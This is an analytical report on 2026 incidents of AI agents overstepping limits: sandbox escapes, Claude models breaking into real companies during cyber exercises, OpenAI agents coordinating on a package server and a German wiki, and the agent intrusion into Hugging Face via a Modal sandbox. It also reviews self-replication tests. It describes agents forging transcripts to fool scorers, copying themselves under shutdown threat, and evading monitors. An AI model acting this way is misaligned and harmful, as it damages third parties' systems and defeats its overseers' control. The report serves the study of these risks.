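OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the user told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, while the test's public instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

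After this and other incidents, OpenAI suspended use of the model and built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource that had been available was gone. It started exploring and logged into the same employee's other running machines. It also tried to get into other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI wrote that it did this "without a good reason".

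The model reached machines outside its own task, which gave it a slightly better network position. OpenAI didn't say that the model ran any work on them, so there is no evidence that it gained compute. It may have been looking for a replacement for the missing resource, but that is a guess. The monitor was built to detect such behavior but missed it, so OpenAI must have found the case by checking the replayed runs another way.

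The model did little harm here by logging into its own user's machines, but the same behavior would be more serious in a company where one employee's machines can reach the payroll or the customer database. Ordinary access control presumably kept the model out of the other employees' machines, and it works whether or not anyone is watching.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

Apart from the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-documented cases of agents entering strangers' systems come from Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed that intrusion, Anthropic checked its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that had happened before the other three.

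All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In each one, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it gained | What it did next |
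|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Administrator access to a third party's machine, and further credentials | Continued until its token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials, and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials, and access to more of its systems | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and continued |
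| Internal research model | Access to one company's web application | Stopped when it realized that the target was real |

In all four incidents, the model gained network access, apparently to find the flag. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it was doing.

In January 2026, Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake prevented that. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that it then turned to a third party's machine, found a password that gave it administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings to get further access. These changes might have outlasted the run, but Anthropic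 hasn't said whether they did. The model stopped only because it had used up its tokens. Its administrator access didn't give it more, because its inference still came from Anthropic.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain money while attempting to publish a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library for Python software. It expected the fictional company to install the package. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the number, it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. It then found a free email provider that let it sign up.

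This is much closer to Omohundro's argument than anything known about ROME is. The model looked for money only because money would have solved the next problem in its task.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to get further into the company's network.

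PyPI's automatic removal was the only outside detection Anthropic mentioned. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic found the three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, though the earliest had happened in April. The AI agent it used for that search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found the fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

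In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models had reasonably believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Even the internal model that stopped may have done so by luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident.

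In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before acting this way, the models always said they were in a simulation. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

Better monitoring might not have caught the worst incident. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Given only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate filter, in place since August, that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors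 reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

### Notes on a German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages for one another on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. They were working on a web research test, and OpenAI had let them read the web but tried to stop them from posting to it. The tasks seem to have had a time limit, and the agents shared answers to help one another finish.

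Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first posts on the wiki to 24 May. A human moderator noticed the messages and cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity increased sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and started making backup copies. Apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July, the posts stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. The messages carried 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, but the agents chose these names themselves, so the number of agents is uncertain.

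The agents gained a form of persistence. What an agent learns during a run is normally lost to other agents when the run ends, but the notes on the wiki remained for later agents to use. The wiki didn't give the agents computing power or access to any protected system, so this persistence is weaker than that of an intruder who can still log in after a clean-up. The agents' apparent purpose was to do better on the test.

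It isn't clear how the agents chose this wiki. Willison suggested that training may have taught them where to look, since OpenAI was training the model at the time. If runs that used the wiki scored higher, reinforcement learning would have made later versions of the model more likely to use it. Deleting the pages wouldn't remove that tendency, because it would be stored in the model's parameters.

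The moderator noticed the posts first but treated them as spam. Four independent researchers later found the messages while searching the internet for traces of AI agents, and published them on 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report, according to Fortune (2026), and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. In a statement the next day, OpenAI said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

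The delay partly reflects how OpenAI classified the case. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reported that the company had treated the wiki case as an example of misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in a way its developer didn't intend. It had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, and had disclosed it within days.

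The researchers soon added ten more sites to their report, and a group of volunteers counted at least 14 with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautioned that most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

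OpenAI was meanwhile reviewing its agents' past activity, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI has said that its review also covers minor abuse such as spam, so the total doesn't show how many cases were serious. In October, however, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" and had discovered them only months after they happened.

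## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the hijacked Modal sandbox

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Several hundred of the agents taking the test got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, using a sandbox that a stranger had rented from the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack. No person told the agents to attack, and they apparently did it to get a better test score.

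All three companies have described the incident. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which gives a technical timeline, on 27 July. Modal published a short statement, and OpenAI published a long technical report. OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

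### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw. The agent must exploit that flaw and retrieve a flag as proof, as in Anthropic's exercises. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

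About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. They installed software through a package server, an internal machine that fetched public software and kept copies. All the agents shared this server, so one agent could leave files there for others to find.

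Agents began doing this in May, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. The same day, other agents with internet access used exposed credentials to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI found no link between that program and the July intrusion, but agents were already running their own programs through other people's cloud accounts.

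On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next evening the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI had trained the internal model while the old board existed, and later found that the training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The model may therefore have kept the habit after OpenAI deleted the messages. The same may have happened with the agents on the German wiki. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

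### From one sandbox to Hugging Face's clusters

The table follows the agents from the rebuilt package server to their last recorded action. The times come from OpenAI, except in the last row.

| Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in a customer's sandbox on Modal |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Agents begin storing files in a stranger's account at another company |
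| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face worker |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a worker |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrator-level access in several clusters |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents enrol the Modal sandbox in Hugging Face's private network |
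| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |

The workers are programs that process the data sets users upload. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of them. They got from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. If that period began with the first command at 16:07, they had this access by about 05:00 the next day.

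Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of them, or 44%, happened on 11 July, when the agents had been using the Modal sandbox for two days. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems, according to the company's timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

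The agents took less than their access allowed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five data sets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent changed some private source code and submitted the change for review, but the change never reached the running service.

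At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Activity dropped, but more than 21 hours later the remaining agents enrolled the Modal sandbox in the private network. They could carry on without the coordinators partly because the message board still held credentials and working methods.

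Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and asked Modal to remove them from the sandbox. Some agents mistook the lockout for a technical fault. One concluded that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

### The sandbox on Modal

The Modal customer had put an application for running CyberGym tests on the internet. According to Modal, anyone could reach it without logging in, and it was built to compile and run whatever code people submitted. The agents submitted code and gained administrator rights inside the customer's container.

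The agents compromised one Modal customer's container, which was rather easy to do. Modal says they never broke out of the container into its platform and that no other customer's workloads were affected. OpenAI and the outside investigators also describe the break-in as limited to one customer. None of them offers a separate examination of Modal's platform, but no account describes the agents reaching another customer or Modal's own systems.

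The customer's access controls didn't keep the agents out, but accounts differ slightly on how weak those controls were. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, describes the application as having a weak key, whereas Modal and OpenAI say it required no authentication. In its list of events, however, OpenAI mentions a key for the application that agents shared on their board.

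Modal's isolation protected its other customers but not Hugging Face, because the agents could use the container's internet connection without escaping from the container. Modal says that public access without a login is never the default. It advises customers to require a login and to let programs connect only to the outside addresses they need. Restricting connections this way could have made the container much less useful as a relay. Under the usual division of responsibility, both measures were up to the customer.

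The agents used the sandbox for about four days. No account says that Modal or its customer noticed them before Hugging Face got in touch. An unfamiliar program would not have looked odd there, since the application was meant to run strangers' programs.

The sandbox also held some of the best evidence, including the agents' logs. Hugging Face recovered these logs while it was stopping the intrusion and matched them with records from its own systems. Much of its public timeline is based on them.

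### What the agents gained

Most of what the agents gained was network position. The table shows what they held and when they lost it or last used it.

| What they held | Whose it was | What it gave them | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server | OpenAI's | A way to the internet and a place for messages | 20 July |
| Sandbox on Modal | A Modal customer's | Position outside OpenAI's network | 13 July |
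| Workers and clusters | Hugging Face's | Position close to private data and credentials | 13 July |
| Membership of a private network | Hugging Face's | Position inside the company's network | 13 July |
| Storage account | A stranger's | Staging space | 13 July |
| Leftover key material | OpenAI's | Persistence | 20 July |

The agents could already reach the internet through the package server, but that server handled only certain kinds of request. From the Modal container, they could run scripts, use stolen credentials and read the replies. The container also helped them reach Hugging Face when direct access from OpenAI's test systems was blocked.

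On the evening of 12 July, the agents enrolled the container in Hugging Face's private network. The container was no faster, but it became far more valuable because it could now reach source code that the company had closed to outsiders. The agents downloaded some of that code within two hours.

The storage account belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents found the user's credentials in a public archive of leaked text. From 9 to 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials, replies from other systems and attack programs. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected the company beyond this account. OpenAI has confirmed break-ins into accounts at four services, but its technical report describes only the storage account and the Modal application in detail.

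On 13 July the agents took over OpenAI's rebuilt package server, stole a key that could be used to create administrator credentials, and left the key material behind. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found it in a part of the server that they could read without logging in. They used it to regain administrator access, which didn't require a hidden program to have kept running in the meantime.

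From there the later agents got far into OpenAI's research systems. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store and gained administrator control of a cluster. This leftover material gave later agents control of machines, which the notes on the German wiki did not.

The agents gained little computing power, and there is little sign that they wanted it. They searched data sets from the Modal container and ran commands on Hugging Face's workers. No account describes them running a language model on a captured machine or mining cryptocurrency.

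No account describes model weights leaving OpenAI. The company doesn't say outright where inference ran, but the evidence suggests it ran on systems OpenAI controlled. According to Hugging Face's timeline, OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure. The agents sent commands out through relays and fetched the results back, which would fit with the models staying in place. OpenAI locked down the internal model's weights by 23 July and stopped all inference with that model on 25 July.

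The hijacked machines could not have kept the agents running if OpenAI had stopped the test. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, so ending the whole operation depended on OpenAI realizing what its agents were doing.

### The alerts

OpenAI had several early chances to intervene. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

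The overloaded server failed late on 4 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator control and created an unauthorized account. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the managers responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents were working together. After OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests, the agents found new flaws.

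Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security signals. It took several signals together to expose the agents. The company then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. It instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

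In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but that it did not know which model was behind it. It had reported the case to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but Willison's summary of OpenAI's August talk dates it to 16 July.

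Just after noon on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving identities and permissions on the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests about five and a half hours later. An agent had solved one of the challenges in the intended way three minutes before they began.

The link emerged almost by accident on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found in the stranger's storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. Its own investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

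The companies took a week after the lockout to make the connection because each had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did, but the traffic came from Modal and ordinary public web services. OpenAI had the agents' full transcripts but was not searching them for an attack on another company, and its responders had treated the earlier alerts as problems inside its own network. Modal was hosting an application that ran code for anyone. The name of OpenAI's server was a strong clue, but the public accounts don't say when Hugging Face first noticed it.

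OpenAI also discovered its role partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came from the later agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, and that attack had contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. If those agents had stuck to their tasks, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this change may matter as much as the new monitor.

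The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under its main computer-crime law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that got loose on the early internet. No one at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack, so it would be hard to prosecute the case the way authorities have prosecuted botnet operators.

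### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The accounts disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were looking more for information about how the scoring program worked than for solutions.

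Their main reason is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But the paper describing the test had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. An agent with an impossible task would fail that check even with the right flag, so the agents looked for a way to fool the scorer. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other test runs at Hugging Face.

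OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out, so the intrusion was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

The investigators had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

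Even so, the investigators' explanation is more convincing than Hugging Face's because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from their commands and the files they opened. An agent that wanted to study the scorer could well have opened the same five data sets as one that wanted to steal solutions.

Under both explanations, the agents took other people's computers and accounts to pass a test. The AI model also found that 66 of the 100 had a broader interest in getting infrastructure or credentials the group could share. This is a modest example of what Bostrom's argument predicts, because the agents had many different tasks but the same access looked useful for nearly all of them.

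The outside investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI restricted their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all their data dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they could not question the internal model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

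The investigators needed that access because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

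The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. They did this to fool a scorer they imagined. About 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries. All the forgeries the investigators found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

### Sacrifice and scruples

Each agent's run ended when it had used up its token budget. The agent that started the main message board worked around this limit by passing its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and many more tokens left. The newer agent went on to direct much of the group's work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that could be traced to the newer agent.

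Some agents also volunteered for experiments that might crash their own sandbox or destroy the program they were supposed to attack, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated. One volunteer with a large budget worried about ending its run early but decided that the sacrifice was "rational."

These agents went further than Bostrom's expendable copies, which share a goal, because many of the agents they helped had different tasks. However, several of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances of scoring well, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

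The transcripts are also relevant to Thorstad's suggestion that scruples might keep language models from seizing power or resources. Agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A third found email credentials in the Modal sandbox and asked the group whether it could write to a researcher for access to private data. That agent dropped the idea after another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

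These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for agents that thought of reporting the others to a human. They found three to six, none of which tried to make a report.

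## Tests of whether models can obtain and keep compute

No account of the Hugging Face intrusion describes an agent installing a model on a captured machine, but researchers have tested whether agents could do this. Most of these experiments test self-replication, meaning that an AI system sets up a working copy of a model on another computer without human help.

### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the RepliBench tests in 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, installing the model on it, and keeping access to the compute. Each of the 20 groups of tasks covers a simplified version of one skill. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

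AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks scores on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The top models did best at obtaining money and compute but struggled to install copies and keep access. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in the real world. The report gives no separate score for the identity checks, so these figures don't show how often the checks stopped a model.

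Another RepliBench result sounds more impressive. As Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, recount, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. But that score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs a success rate of only about 7% to reach it:

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.

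An agent that could retry for free might manage with 7%. An agent whose account gets blocked after one failed identity check could not.

RepliBench also scores each skill separately, while a real agent would need all of them in a row. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages would pass all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and the models of 2025 had less than a 60% chance at the later stages.

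By then, other researchers had made a much stronger claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), that existing AI systems could already copy themselves. Leading developers had reported that year that their own systems could not. In a later experiment that Air and colleagues cite, a small open-weight model succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine.

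### Copying under threat of shutdown

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested whether agents would copy themselves to stay in operation. The researchers ran each agent as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a common program for running containers on many machines. They told the agent to keep its service available and warned it that the cluster was short of resources. An automated process then kept shutting down copies of the service. To pass, the agent had to set up a separate service that this process wouldn't shut down.

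Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new copy in some runs, but only seven ever set up the separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of its runs, compared with 40% for the same model with extended reasoning. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per variant, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Many of the failures wasted computing power. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, kept expanding the service that was being shut down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to run more than three copies in 80% of its runs but set up a separate service in only 20%. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already succeeded, then saw that the old service was still shrinking and created another one it didn't need.

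These agents had a much easier task than a runaway agent would. They already had permission to start programs on the cluster, so they didn't have to break into anything, pay for anything or move a model's weights to a new machine. They were also told to take appropriate measures to keep the service available, so an agent that set up a separate service was arguably following instructions, even though doing so stopped the cluster from saving resources.

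An earlier experiment by the same laboratory is more worrying in this respect. Its agents had to keep a service running smoothly under a changing load. Some models responded to a threat of shutdown by copying themselves, even when their instructions prohibited it. Some highly capable models stayed within their limits throughout, so capability alone didn't determine the behaviour.

The newest models in the shutdown test date from May 2025, almost nine months before Liu and colleagues published the results. Newer models might well do better.

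### The Palisade study

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published experiments in May 2026 in which an agent had to break into a target before it could copy anything. The researchers named the target and told the agent to install a working model there, along with the agent's control program. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

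| Model doing the work | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
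| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The main result is that the success rate for producing a working copy rose from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary system administration, moving a large model to a new machine and getting it running, rather than from better hacking. Opus 4 gained administrator access to the target in all 36 attempts, but it copied the weights in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.6 gained access in 35 of the 36 attempts it didn't refuse, copied the weights in all 35, and got 29 copies working.

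Even Opus 4 always got in because the targets were very weak. Each ran a web application that the researchers had built with a single, easily exploited flaw. There was no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. Each application also held login details for the machine it ran on, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. The targets also had enough GPU memory and disk space for the model, which few servers on the internet have.

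The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights stay on their developers' servers. Bostrom's argument about expendable copies assumes that every copy has the same goal, but a Qwen model installed by a Claude agent may not share that agent's goal.

The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India. At each step, it broke into the next machine and started a copy of itself there. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, though Air and colleagues had set each machine up to find the next one. They stopped the experiment after the third copy. If each step succeeded 33% of the time, as in the main experiment, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. They describe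 only this one chain and give no success rate for others like it.

Longer chains succeeded less often in the main test environment. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, excluding refusals. The later targets had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse. Nearly all the copies could still break into their targets, and most failures came after the break-in.

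Palisade also built a simulator to show how far such agents might spread. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator used Opus's results to project 13,000 copies within 12 hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. It assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that the world was fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasted this with the view of Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, who said researchers often test in environments "like soft jelly". He thought the results might look far less alarming in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

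### A hardened network

AISI's next results weakened half of O'Reilly's objection. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

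AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The table gives the figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
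| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

Three conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. No security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models some access they weren't supposed to have at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. The published summaries don't show how much the error helped.

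Zero Energy measured whether a model could take over a network, but not whether it could then run anything useful there. Palisade tested that second step, but on very weak machines. Together, the results make it plausible that a model from late 2026 could do both. However, neither test required a model to do both in one run, and AISI arranged the inference for the models in Zero Energy.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is not very reassuring either, because a model that fails against a well-built network can still gain machines if it is free to look for badly protected ones. Agents using that model took part in the July intrusion, which relied on an application that would run anyone's code.

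### What the tests leave out

This freedom to choose is one reason why a test with willing targets can mislead in both directions. Palisade's researchers owned the targets, pointed the agent at them and supplied the GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, so their success rates are far too high for a typical machine on the internet. But an agent in the test had one target, while an agent on the internet could try another. Even at a success rate of 6%, an agent that attacked 50 equally weak servers would have a 95% chance of capturing at least one:

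1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

That assumes the attempts are independent and that none of the failures gets the agent caught.

Testing without defenders overstates how well agents can obtain compute and, especially, keep it. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks lack active defenders and that models pay no penalty for setting off alerts. A very alert security team could stop a break-in that takes 15 hours, but many teams are slower. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days, while a copy in their study took 30 to 60 minutes to make. A team that slow would be too late to stop the break-in but could still remove the copy, as Hugging Face removed the agents from its clusters.

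Nobody in these experiments was waiting for a bill or wondering why their own work had slowed down. The two GPUs that ran Qwen3.5-122B rent for $5 to $8 an hour. If each of the simulator's 13,000 copies occupied a pair like that, they would together tie up hardware worth

13,000 × $5 to $8 = $65,000 to $104,000 an hour.

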